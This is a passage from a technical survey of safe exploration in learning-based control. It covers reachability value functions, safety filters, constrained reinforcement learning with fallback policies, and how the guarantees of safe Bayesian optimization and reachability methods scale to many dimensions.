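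A designer who knows only that the brakes deliver between 5 and 8 m/s² can treat the missing braking force as a disturbance of up to 3 m/s². The worst case is always the full 3 m/s², so the value function becomes d − v²/10 and the car starts braking at 40 meters. This is safe on both wet and dry roads, but on a dry road the car brakes 15 meters earlier than it has to.

### Acting only at the boundary

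A least-restrictive filter lets the learner take any action, even a very bad one, while V(x) is positive, and switches to the safest action when V(x) reaches zero. The system's state changes continuously, so it can leave the safe set only by crossing the boundary, where V(x) is zero. Control at the boundary is therefore enough to keep it inside.

For the car, the filter does nothing until 25 meters and then applies the brakes fully. In control-affine systems, where the input has a linear effect, the safest action is generally an extreme one, such as full braking. If this action pushes the system slightly back into the safe set, the learner regains control, heads back to the boundary, and triggers the filter again. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) describes the resulting behavior as often either conservative or chattering (rapid switching of the control input).

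A barrier filter avoids the abrupt switch, and V can serve as its barrier. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, prove that at almost every state in the safe set, some action keeps V from falling under any disturbance within the limits. The barrier condition is weaker because it allows V to fall at a limited rate. V therefore satisfies it wherever V is smooth enough, and no other barrier for the same model can certify a larger set. If the car uses V with λ = 1 per second, the filter starts to require gentle braking at 45 meters. If the car is still moving at 20 m/s, the required braking is 4 m/s² at 35 meters and the full 8 m/s² at 25 meters. The ride is smoother, but the filter intervenes 20 meters earlier than the abrupt switch would.

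Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, build the permitted decrease into the value function. As *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) presents it, their function multiplies the margin at each future moment by a factor that grows exponentially with time. The factor is always positive, so it changes the size of the margins but not their signs. Choi and colleagues prove that the safety guarantee stays the same, and use the function in a quadratic program like the one for ordinary barriers.

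Wang and colleagues compared several barriers on a simulated race car with five state variables and limits on acceleration and steering. They computed V on a grid, used it as the reference for the true safe set, and ran the car 100 times with each barrier. With V itself as the barrier, the car had no collisions. With a high-order barrier, which ignored the acceleration limits, it avoided collisions in only 68 runs. That barrier's false-safe rate, the rate at which it classified unsafe states as safe, was 25.5%. It also ignored the car's speed limits, so ignoring the acceleration limits may not explain the whole difference.

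### Learning the disturbance limit in flight

The designer still has to choose the disturbance limit. If it is wide, the safe set may be too small for the learner to explore, but real disturbances may exceed a narrow limit. Fisac and colleagues let the system measure its model's errors and adjust the limit as it runs.

They describe the motion as a known model plus an unknown error d(x), which depends on the state. Each time the system measures its acceleration, the difference from the model's prediction gives a reading of d. A Gaussian process turns these readings into a mean and a standard deviation at every state, and the new disturbance limit is the range

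mean ± 1.96 standard deviations.

If the Gaussian process describes the error well, this range contains the error with 95% probability at any one state. Solving the game again with the new range then gives a new value function and fallback policy.

This takes seconds or minutes, and during that time the system relies on the old solution. The framework therefore checks whether the old range is still plausible after each reading by recomputing the probability that the error at the current state lies within it. Suppose the range was built around a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so it runs from −1.96 to 1.96. If new readings move the mean to 1.5 and the standard deviation stays the same, the probability drops from 95% to about 68%. When the probability falls below a chosen threshold, the filter applies the fallback policy, even if the system is still well inside the safe set.

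Turning back early helps because the disturbance range doesn't have to be correct everywhere. V is like height on a hill, with the boundary of the safe set at height zero. To leave the safe set, the system has to cross every contour line between its current height and zero. Fisac and colleagues prove that if the range is correct at every point on just one of these contours, the fallback policy keeps the system from dropping below that contour. A system that turns back while it is still high up has more contours below it on which the range could be correct.

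The strongest form of their check would compute the probability that such a contour exists, which is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever, provided the Gaussian process is right. However, this involves the joint probability that the range is correct at many points, and the numerical methods of the time could handle only about 25. Their experiments used the simpler check at the current state, which guarantees only that V does not fall at that moment, with at least the threshold probability.

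#### Three experiments with quadrotors

The test vehicles were quadrotors that learned to control their altitude in a room 2.8 meters high. The failure set was contact with the floor or ceiling, and the model treated the vehicle as a point that moves up and down.

The first experiment tested the least-restrictive filter alone, with a fixed disturbance limit of ±1.5 m/s². The quadrotor had to alternate between hovering at 1.5 meters and at 0.1 meters. Its learning controller started in mid-air with every parameter set to zero, so the vehicle initially fell. At the boundary of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust and the vehicle leveled off just above the floor. It chattered there for a while because the learner made little progress whenever it briefly regained control. After about 40 seconds the learner got the vehicle to climb, and after 60 seconds the vehicle was roughly following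 its target. The vehicle never crashed, but the filter slowed the learning because the data from its interventions did not show how the learner's own commands would have worked.

In the second experiment, the quadrotor started with a hand-tuned controller and the same limit of ±1.5 m/s², but it could revise the limit. After 10 seconds of flight, it computed a new range from the data, which took about 2 seconds. This range was too narrow in places, which made the safe set too large. The vehicle soon measured errors close to the edge of the range, so its confidence dropped and the filter repeatedly stopped it from approaching the floor. A further update, based on 20 seconds of data, produced a safe set between the first two in size. The vehicle then followed its target again, and low confidence triggered no more interventions.

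The third experiment introduced a disturbance that the model did not include. A lighter quadrotor followed a slow up-and-down path with a fixed limit of ±2 m/s². After about 45 seconds, the researchers switched on a fan on the floor that blew at the vehicle from the side. Without the confidence check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With the check, it detected the mismatch, stayed out of the affected region and did not hit the ground.

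The fan test shows that the filter can react to a false assumption before the vehicle hits the ground, but Fisac and colleagues report only one flight with the check and one without. The fan also pointed slightly upward, so its effect grew as the vehicle descended, and the first discrepancies appeared while there was still room to turn back. The theory similarly assumes that the error changes at a limited rate from one state to the next.

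Some errors give no such warning. A driver who brakes gently at 3 m/s² gets the deceleration that the model predicts, whether the brakes can deliver 8 m/s² or only 5. The error appears only under hard braking, which a least-restrictive filter postpones until the car is 25 meters from the wall. By then V is falling by 7.5 meters per second despite full braking, and correcting the model cannot prevent the crash.

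In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai also start from a conservative safe set and update it as the robot learns about its dynamics. They train a safe policy in simulation, then use it to generate the new sets while the robot is running.

### Approximating the value function with reinforcement learning

A grid is impractical for systems with many state variables. Reinforcement learning can estimate V from sampled transitions instead, but the recursion needs a change first. Suppose a parked car has a margin of 1 and stays where it is. The recursion for its state is V = min{1, V}. This is true for V = 1, the correct value, but also for every number below 1. A grid solver starts from V = l and gets the right answer. If a learner starts from an arbitrary guess of −3, the update leaves it at −3.

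Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max_u V(x′) }

For the parked car, V = 1 is now the only solution. With γ = 0.9, each update shrinks the error by a tenth, so a guess of −3 becomes −2.6 and then −2.24. Such an update is called a contraction. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this property guarantees that temporal-difference learning, which updates each state's value from the estimated value of the next state, converges to the unique solution. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version of the recursion that includes an opponent.

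However, the unique solution is no longer the true V. Suppose a failure is unavoidable, and the margin is 10 at every step until it happens and −1 from then on. The true value is −1 throughout, but the discounted value k steps before the failure is 10 − 11γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, this is negative only for the last nine steps before the failure, so the learner classifies earlier states as safe even though failure is already unavoidable. Wang and colleagues used γ = 0.9995 for their race car, which in this example would make the value negative for the last 190 steps.

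The discount can only overestimate the value, because it replaces part of the minimum with the current margin, which is never smaller than the minimum. As γ approaches 1, the discounted value approaches the true V, but each update corrects less of a wrong guess. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) discusses other discounted value functions that preserve the meaning of the reachable set and still lead to contractions.

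Even with a better discount, the convergence guarantee would cover only exact values at each state, whereas large systems need a neural network, which approximates them. The learner also has to encounter failures to learn where they are, so it usually trains in a simulator, and the simulator becomes part of the prior. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows what can go wrong when the simulator is itself a learned model. The training data did not include a car entering one of two forbidden regions, and when the model simulated the car driving into that region, it showed the car jumping to a safe place.

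In the race-car comparison, the approximation was nevertheless quite accurate. Reinforcement learning had a false-safe rate of 1.45%, and 99% of runs were collision-free. When the network received the car's position relative to the track instead of its coordinates, the false-safe rate fell to 0.22% and there were no collisions. Wang and colleagues could measure the false-safe rates only because the system was small enough to compute the true V on a grid.

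For larger systems, they describe a statistical check that simulates the filtered system from randomly chosen states the filter certifies as safe. If 688 runs produce no failure, then with 99.9% confidence at most 1% of the certified states lead to failure within the simulated period. That percentage depends on how the test draws its starting states, so the bound no longer holds if the system meets a different mix of states in use.

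## Trusted fallback policies in constrained reinforcement learning

Reachability analysis computes a fallback policy from a model of motion. Designers often have no model good enough for that, but they may have a fallback they trust, such as a cautious controller trained in a simulator, a way back to the starting point, or a mentor the learner can ask. Research on such priors mostly describes the task as a constrained Markov decision process.

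### Why penalties come too late

In a constrained Markov decision process, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), incurs a cost c(s, a), and moves to a new state with probabilities that it doesn't know. The agent looks for the policy that solves

maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

Here E is the expected value, d is the safety budget, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The discount applies to harm as well as reward, so with γ = 0.99, a collision 100 steps from now counts only 0.37 times as much as one now.

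A common way to solve the problem is to turn the constraint into a penalty. The agent maximizes reward minus λ times cost, and adjusts λ after each run:

new λ = old λ + η · (measured cost − d), but never below 0.

Suppose a rover can take a shortcut with reward 10 and cost 3, or a detour with reward 6 and no cost, and the budget is 1. The shortcut looks better until λ exceeds 4/3. If λ starts at 0 and η is 0.1, each shortcut raises λ by 0.2, so the rover takes the shortcut seven times before it tries the detour. After that, each detour lowers λ by 0.1, and the rover settles into one shortcut for every two detours. Its average cost then equals the budget, but it exceeded the budget on each of the first seven runs and still exceeds it on every third run. A higher initial λ would reduce the number of shortcuts at the start, but the rover would still have to take the shortcut to find out that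 it has a cost.

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) describes methods for constrained Markov decision processes as offering safety only in deployment, not during training. In a simulation from *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023), an agent had to cross a narrow bridge on a 20-by-20 grid, where each move had a 4% chance of slipping in another direction. During training, an ordinary learner with a penalty for failure entered unsafe cells in an average of 990.5 out of 1,500 episodes and found a near-optimal route in only about half of the experiments.

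### Keeping a way back

Most exploration methods assume that an agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. A crashed helicopter can't get back into the air, so the assumption fails for most physical systems. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turn it into a safety requirement. Their agent has a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible worlds, and a home state. An exploration policy is safe at level q if there is a return policy such that

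P(the agent gets home when recalled at a random time T) ≥ q,

where the probability covers both chance events and uncertainty about which world is the true one.

The agent needs a single return policy that works in every possible world. Suppose the only way home leads left in one possible world and up in another, and a wrong turn is fatal. A way home exists in both worlds, but the agent doesn't know which one to take, so leaving home is unsafe. The agent also can't plan with the average of the possible worlds. If a slope is always climbable in one of two equally likely worlds and never in the other, the average world gives each attempt a 50% chance, so an agent that keeps trying eventually succeeds there. But the real agent has a 50% chance of being stuck forever. Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of forbidden states is not enough, because the same action in the same state can belong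 to both a safe policy and an unsafe one.

Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The proof converts 3SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, into a question about returning home. In the converted problem, the way home passes through one gate per clause, and each gate opens only if at least one of the clause's three terms is true. The agent considers all assignments equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when a satisfying assignment exists.

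Moldovan and Abbeel avoid this difficulty with a stricter requirement that a computer can check efficiently. They plan with the average world but subtract a penalty for uncertainty from every move. If a climb is possible with probability p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p) per attempt, or 0.32 for p = 0.8. The average world needs 1.25 attempts per success, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the estimated chance of getting home is 0.6, while the true chance is 0.8. The estimated risk is twice the true risk, so the agent may decline some trips that are safe enough.

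They tested the method on a simulated rover on a real stretch of Martian terrain, 2 km by 1 km. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. An explorer without the safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, and reduced the uncertainty of its map by 3,214 units of entropy. At a safety level of 0.98 the reduction was 7,680, and at 0.70 it was 35,975. The safety requirement helped exploration here because a stranded rover gathers no more information. The rover replanned after every step and treated its current position as the new home, so the safety level limited the risk of each plan but not the risk of the whole 15,000-step expedition.

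### Running only certified policies

Instead of a route home, a learner can start from whole policies that satisfy the budget. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, extend the idea behind SafeOpt from controller settings to policies in a constrained Markov decision process. Their algorithm, ActSafe, learns a model of motion that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every state and action. All models within the uncertainty band count as plausible. For each policy π, the pessimistic cost is the highest expected cost under any of them:

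P(π) = max over plausible models f of [expected total cost of π under f].

If the budget is 0.5 and the plausible models give costs between 0.2 and 0.7, ActSafe rejects the policy, even if the most likely cost is 0.4.

In the first phase, ActSafe ignores the reward and runs the certified policy expected to pass through the most uncertain states and actions, then updates the model with the new data. This narrows the set of plausible models, which lowers the pessimistic costs and allows more policies to be certified. After a set number of episodes, ActSafe switches to maximizing reward among the certified policies. No other policy takes over during an episode, so ActSafe has to certify each policy for the whole episode in advance.

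As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They assume a nonempty set of policies known to be safe, slope limits on the motion and the cost, Gaussian noise, and a bound on the RKHS norm of the true dynamics. Safe Bayesian optimization also relies on the last assumption, which its users cannot check. The theorem also gives the number of episodes the first phase needs before the final policy is nearly as good as any the learner could have reached safely. That number grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64 or more.

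In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks with Gaussian process models, ActSafe incurred no costs during ten episodes of exploration. A version that used only the most likely model violated the constraints, though it ended with a higher reward.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and used the disagreement between the networks to measure uncertainty. The learner no longer had a safe seed. It first collected data for 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total, with no penalty for violations. After this warm-up, it still violated constraints, but much less than earlier methods did. A robot would still have to survive the warm-up, which As and colleagues justify by comparing it to a period of supervised operation.

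### A prior policy that takes over

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let the learner try policies that it hasn't certified, and keep a cautious prior policy ready to take over. The prior policy can come from a simulator or from recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, repeats these steps:

1. **Model.** It fits a model of motion to all the data so far, again with an uncertainty at each state and action.
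2. **Pessimistic cost.** For each state and action, it estimates the cost of taking that action and following the prior policy from then on. To be pessimistic, it adds a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty at every step.
3. **Takeover check.** Before each action on the real system, it adds the cost incurred so far to the pessimistic future cost. If the sum is below the budget, the learner's action goes ahead. Otherwise the prior policy acts.
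4. **Practice in the model.** The learner trains on simulated runs that end as soon as the prior policy would take over. At that point it receives a low estimate of the reward that the prior policy would still collect. It also earns a bonus for visiting uncertain states.

Suppose the budget is 5 and a race car has already incurred a cost of 2. If the pessimistic future cost of the next action is 2.5, the total is 4.5 and the car may take the action. If that action turns out to cost 1 and the following one has a pessimistic future cost of 2.2, the total is 5.2, so the prior policy takes over. This keeps the expected total within the budget, because the first check already included the cost of falling back right after the first action. An unlucky run can still exceed the budget, because the check uses expected costs.

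Ending the simulated runs early gives the learner a reason to avoid the takeover point, provided that the learner can earn more reward than the prior policy. When Wendl and colleagues stopped ending runs early, the learner kept triggering the takeover and never found the best safe behavior.

Their theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the expected cost is within the budget in every episode. It needs the same kinds of smoothness and noise assumptions as ActSafe's, with known constants. The prior policy must satisfy the budget under every initially plausible model, and its expected future cost from every state must be no higher than the best safe policy's. This second condition is demanding because an exploring learner may hand over control in states that the prior policy would never enter on its own.

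A second theorem bounds the total reward lost over N episodes by a multiple of Γ^(7/2) · √N, where Γ measures how much information the data can provide about the dynamics. ActSafe has no such bound, since it may collect almost no reward during its first phase. The average loss per episode goes to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7), which restricts the result to very smooth dynamics.

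The uncertainty penalty in the theorem is also very large. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, a noise level of 0.1, a confidence multiplier of 3 and costs of at most 1 per step, its weight is about 8,900. A model uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add almost 9 to the estimated cost of a single step. In the experiments, the researchers chose the weight themselves and used neural networks as the models, so the tests show how well the design works but don't confirm the guarantee.

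SOOPER stayed within the budget in all five simulated tasks in which the prior policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. It also ran on a small physical race car, controlled 60 times per second, that had to reach a goal behind three tires. Over five repetitions, it roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and kept the average cost within the budget throughout. The cost of hitting a tire was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so the car could stay within the budget even if it touched a tire.

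A simple emergency maneuver could also serve as the fallback, but it would be less useful. In a simulated navigation task, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal and compared SOOPER with a learner that braked whenever it came too close to danger. Both stayed safe, but the braking learner improved more slowly, even though it started from the same trained policy. Braking only stops the robot, whereas a prior policy trained to reach the larger goal keeps it moving toward the smaller one.

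### Why an accurate prior led to more failures

The bridge experiments of Mitta and colleagues test a prior about motion instead of a trusted policy. The agent can see unsafe cells up to two steps away, but it starts with only a belief about how often it slips. For each action, it estimates the probability of entering an unsafe cell within two steps, assuming it then acts as safely as it can. It adds a margin for its uncertainty (three standard deviations at 90% confidence) and rejects actions whose total exceeds a risk limit. The margin shrinks as the agent revisits a state.

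Mitta and colleagues compared three priors. The accurate prior assigned the true probability, 1%, to slipping in each wrong direction. The vague prior assigned 6.25%, and the uninformative prior made all directions equally likely. The table gives averages over ten agents.

| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
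| Uninformative | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| Vague | 0.33 | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 |
| Vague | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |

With a risk limit of 0.01, the agent with the accurate prior failed almost 30 times as often as the one with the vague prior. It correctly judged that walking right beside an unsafe cell carried a 1% risk, which the limit allowed, so it regularly walked there. The agent with the vague prior overestimated the risk and stayed one cell further away. The problem was that the limit applied to each decision rather than to the whole crossing. Three steps at a 1% risk each give a failure rate of about 3% per episode, which is roughly the rate the agent with the accurate prior had. When the researchers lowered the limit to 0.0033, the accurate prior led to almost as few failures as the vague one,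 and more crossings.

The vague prior's advantage also depended on which moves the agent could make. When the agent could move diagonally as well, it crossed only 17.6 times and failed 14.5 times with the vague prior, compared with 391.7 crossings and 15.4 failures with the accurate prior. Exaggerating a risk can protect an agent by accident, but tightening the limit gives a designer better control over how cautious the agent is.

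### Declining to act

An agent whose policy works well in familiar situations may be able to stay safe by doing nothing in unfamiliar ones. Liaw and Plaut's impossibility result covers situations far from anything familiar, but they also give an algorithm for situations drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The agent again either commits to its policy or abstains. The reward for committing has a known slope limit L and is at most 1, but it has no lower limit.

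Other work on safe fallback actions usually assumes that the harm per step has a limit and that the fallback leaves a known part of the harm budget unused. For example, if the fallback's expected harm is 0.3, the budget is 0.5 and no action can cause more than 1 unit of harm, the agent can take an arbitrary action with probability 0.28 and still meet the budget on average. This reasoning fails when the harm from a single mistake has no upper limit.

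Liaw and Plaut use distance instead. Their agent always abstains in situations further than ln T from the familiar reference point, where T is the number of rounds. It divides the region within that distance into small cubes and commits in each cube until it can conclude from the data, with high confidence, that committing there is harmful. It then abstains in that cube from then on. The agent therefore takes some harmful actions inside the region, but the slope limit caps the damage from each one. With a slope limit of L = 2 and 10,000 rounds, the region has a radius of 9.2, so a single commitment can lose at most about 18.

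For situations described by n numbers, the expected regret, or total shortfall, grows no faster than

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T).

The first term covers learning inside the region, and the second covers opportunities missed outside it. Both go to zero when divided by T, for any fixed distribution, but the convergence can be very slow. An agent that always abstains loses at most 1 per round. With one input variable and all constants set to 1, the bound falls below 1 per round only after more than 20 million rounds. With ten variables, the exponent is already 11/12.

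### When no fallback is safe

Abstaining works in this model because it always earns exactly zero, but a helicopter pilot can't abstain in mid-air. Moldovan and Abbeel describe how novice pilots of model helicopters stay low enough to land safely if they shut off the motor. Shutting off the motor is a safe fallback only in some states, so the learner has to stay in those states until it has a better fallback. Wendl and colleagues therefore criticize an earlier method for assuming that an emergency stop is available in every state.

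In other tasks, even the starting state offers no safe option. Mitta and colleagues used the video game *Pac-Man*, in which a ghost chases the agent through a maze, so standing still is dangerous too. When no action meets the risk limit, their agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The ghost caught it 77 times before its overall success rate passed 75%, in the 311th episode. An ordinary learner with a penalty lost all 1,500 episodes. Choosing the least risky action helped but did not guarantee survival. On the Martian terrain, no exploration was possible at a safety level of 1.0, and the operator had to accept some chance of losing the rover.

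An agent can also practice where failure is harmless. Roderick and colleagues use the example of a tightrope walker who trains on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. Their algorithm receives a list of such pairs of analogous situations. For each pair, someone has to supply a number Δ that bounds the total difference in the probabilities of what happens next, summed over all outcomes. If both ropes behave identically, Δ is 0, and everything the walker learns on the low rope applies to the high one. They prove that, with high probability, an agent given these analogies and bounds and an initial set of safe actions never takes a dangerous action. If wind between the towers makes the true Δ 0.1, a fall that never happens on the low rope can have a probability of up to 5% at every step on the high one.

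## How the guarantees change as dimensions grow

Most of the examples so far involve only a few numbers, such as two controller gains or a car's distance and speed. A walking robot has dozens of joint angles and speeds, and a small camera image contains tens of thousands of color values. Safety methods become hard to use with far fewer dimensions than these, because the space they have to cover grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This problem is called the curse of dimensionality.

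A grid with 100 points per dimension has a million cells in three dimensions and a trillion in six. At four bytes per cell, the first grid takes up 4 megabytes and the second 4 terabytes.

As dimensions grow, the number of measurements becomes a limit before memory does. In the earlier one-measurement example with a norm bound of 2, the learner could certify every point within 0.47 length scales, which is a ball of radius 0.236 if the length scale is 0.5. Matching the area of a unit square takes at least 6 such balls, but matching the volume of a ten-dimensional unit cube takes over 700,000. These counts are only illustrative, because nearby observations jointly certify more than each does alone, and a learner rarely needs to certify the whole cube. Still, running a robot hundreds of thousands of times to tune ten parameters is impractical.

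### Tuning many parameters

In safe Bayesian optimization, the number of parameters to tune matters more than the number of variables that describe the robot's state. GoSafeOpt could handle a seven-joint arm because it searched only over controller parameters. SafeOpt needs a grid over the parameters, which makes it hard to use with more than three, according to Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019) in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*.

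LineBO searches along one line at a time instead of over the whole space. It draws a line through the best setting found so far, runs Bayesian optimization along it, and draws another line through the new best setting. A grid on one line might have 100 points, whereas a full grid over 40 parameters would have 10⁸⁰ points. All the lines share one Gaussian process, so measurements on one line also inform the others. The safe version, SafeLineBO, runs SafeOpt on each line. It keeps SafeOpt's safety guarantee and all its assumptions, so someone still has to supply a bound on the RKHS norm.

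The line search makes each step cheap, but finding the best setting can still take very many steps. For random lines and no safety constraint, Kirschner and colleagues prove that after K lines the gap to the best value is at most on the order of

(ln(1/δ)/K)^(2/(dₑ − 1)),

plus the error of the individual line searches. Here dₑ is the number of directions in which the function actually varies. If dₑ is 3, halving this bound takes twice as many lines. If dₑ is 11, it takes 32 times as many. Near an optimum, where the function is bowl-shaped, the cost grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, so the method is best at improving a setting that is already decent.

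SafeLineBO can also miss settings that SafeOpt would find. Suppose the safe set is U-shaped, with the seed at one tip and the best setting at the other. SafeOpt can expand the known safe region around the bend. SafeLineBO starts each line search from the best setting so far, so nothing moves its starting point into the bend if the values there are lower.

Kirschner and colleagues tested the method on SwissFEL, a large X-ray laser whose operators must regularly readjust many parameters. They tuned up to 40 parameters, though they show only one run with all 40. In a direct comparison, the safe version kept the laser's pulse energy above its lower limit. Within about 15 minutes, the optimizer found a higher pulse energy than the experts' previous setting. The machine also has a limit on electron losses, but the test did not enforce it because the loss monitors were unavailable.

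LineBO is no longer among the best optimizers for problems with many parameters. *BOIDS* (2024) suggests this is because LineBO's search directions are random and a single line offers few candidates.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* removes the grid in a different way. LoSBO's slope rule certifies a ball around each measured point as safe, so a variant called LoS-GP-UCB can search each ball with ordinary gradient-based optimization and try the most promising point from any of them. The variant keeps LoSBO's safety guarantee in any number of dimensions.

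The researchers ran LoS-GP-UCB on test functions with two, six and ten inputs. The ten-dimensional function was a single smooth peak, exp(−4‖x‖²), and each run started at a height of 0.4, which is about 0.48 from the top in any number of dimensions. On this function, every step uphill also increases safety. The test therefore shows that the computation scales to ten dimensions, but gives little evidence about functions with several peaks or a narrow safe region. As in the LoSBO tests, the researchers took the slope limit from the test functions.

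Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, accepted a weaker, probabilistic safety constraint and explored locally. They applied their algorithm to models of muscles and bones, and to nerve stimulation that moves a person's body.

### Why success at optimization does not certify safety

Bayesian optimization without a safety constraint now works with thousands of parameters. Much of the progress came from making the length scale proportional to √D, where D is the number of parameters, which assumes smoother functions as D grows. In the ball example, this would raise the length scale from 0.5 to about 1.6 in ten dimensions, and 8 balls would have enough volume instead of over 700,000. The reduction would come entirely from the stronger smoothness assumption, since the learner has no more data than before.

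In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2026) take this idea to its limit by assuming that the function is linear. An ordinary linear model performs badly because it always sends the search to the edge of the permitted region, where a linear function is highest. They fix this by mapping the inputs onto a sphere, where every point is equally far from the center. With that change, linear models matched the best existing methods on tasks with 60 to more than 6,000 parameters.

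Linear models succeed in these tasks even though few real functions are linear. A linear model with D inputs has D + 1 coefficients, and the number of measurements is often close to D. Doumont and colleagues argue that so little data can barely determine a linear function, let alone a more complicated one. A linear model can also approximate a curved function near one point, which may be enough to find an improvement.

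If a learner has 50 measurements of a function with 100 parameters, infinitely many linear functions fit them exactly. An optimizer can pick one and follow it uphill, and a bad choice wastes one trial. A safety certificate, however, has to hold for every function that the assumptions allow. Unless the assumptions also limit the slope, some of those functions fall far below the safety threshold as soon as the learner moves in a direction that its measurements don't cover.

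The same problem affects the length scales of a Gaussian process. *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (Tang, Muthyala and Paulson, 2026) studies models that fit a separate length scale for each parameter. The fit depends on these length scales only through the distances between pairs of measured points. Ten measurements form 45 pairs, so with more than 45 parameters, some changes to the length scales leave the fit unchanged but alter the predictions at new points.

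A two-parameter example shows why this matters for safety. A learner measures the value 1 at two settings that differ only in the first parameter, so the data contain no information about the second length scale. The next candidate differs from one of these settings by 1 in the second parameter. The correlation between the values at those two points is 0.95 if the second length scale is 3, and 0.61 if it is 1. With a norm bound of 2, a threshold of 0 and no noise, the learner can certify the candidate as safe only if the correlation is at least 0.89. It therefore certifies the candidate if it assumes the longer length scale but not if it assumes the shorter one, although both fit the data equally well.

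Tang and colleagues found that a single shared length scale often led to better optimization than separate ones, even on functions whose true length scales differed between parameters. When they fitted separate length scales in 50 and 100 dimensions with a common fitting method, the average was well above the true value. Errors in this direction are dangerous, since length scales that were too long caused unsafe trials in the SafeOpt experiments described earlier. Stenger and colleagues also stress that safety depends heavily on these settings.

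### Reachability beyond six variables

Grids are practical only up to about six state variables, but some larger systems split into parts that a computer can solve separately. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2018) does this for a ten-variable model of a quadrotor near hover. Forward and sideways motion each involve four variables, and vertical motion involves two. With 100 points per variable, the three separate grids have about 200 million cells in total, compared with 10²⁰ for a single grid.

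If the quadrotor only has to stay inside a room and each part has its own control input, the combined answer is exact, because the quadrotor is safe when each part can stay within its own limits. The quadrotor hits an obstacle only if all its coordinates fall within the obstacle at the same moment, so it may avoid a collision by moving sideways first and upward later. Separate solutions miss such combinations and can therefore label too many states unsafe. The method also assumes the parts are nearly independent, which is reasonable near hover but not in a sharp, steeply tilted turn.

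Other methods replace the grid with a neural network. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2021) trains a network to satisfy the reachability equation at randomly chosen states and times. Bansal and Tomlin used it on problems with up to ten state variables, such as two cars meeting in a narrow passage. The network does not guarantee safety on its own, because it may satisfy the equation well on average and still give a positive value to some states from which a crash is unavoidable.

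A statistical check can recover part of the guarantee. Lin and Bansal (2023) describe one in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*. They simulate the learned controller from many random states and look for failures among the states that the network classifies as safe. If the highest value the network assigns to any failing state is 0.2, for example, the filter can treat only states with values above 0.2 as safe. They applied the check to problems with up to nine state variables.

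The number of simulations required doesn't depend on the system's dimension. The earlier test needed 688 runs without a failure to limit the share of failing states to 1%. Lowering that share to 0.1% with the same confidence takes 6,905 runs without a failure, whether the system has three variables or 300.

As the number of dimensions grows, the remaining 0.1% of the volume can contain a region that spans more of each variable's range. A cube with 0.1% of the total volume covers a tenth of each variable's range in three dimensions and half of it in ten. A system could pass the test and still fail throughout such a cube.

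Disturbances add another difficulty, because finding the worst one takes a lot of computation. *ISAACS*, by Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023), trains two networks against each other in a simulator, one to control the system and the other to make it fail by choosing disturbances within the designer's limits. Because a weak opponent makes the controller look safer than it is, the ISAACS filter also checks each action before allowing it, by computing all the states that the fallback policy could lead to under the permitted disturbances. The test system was a simulated race car with five variables.

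A later method from the same line of work, *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), handled the full 36-variable motion of a four-legged robot and ran on physical robots. Before each action, its filter simulates one contest between the fallback policy and the learned opponent. This takes much less computation than working out every possible outcome, but it protects the robot only if the opponent produces disturbances at least as bad as the real ones.

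### Verifying a neural barrier

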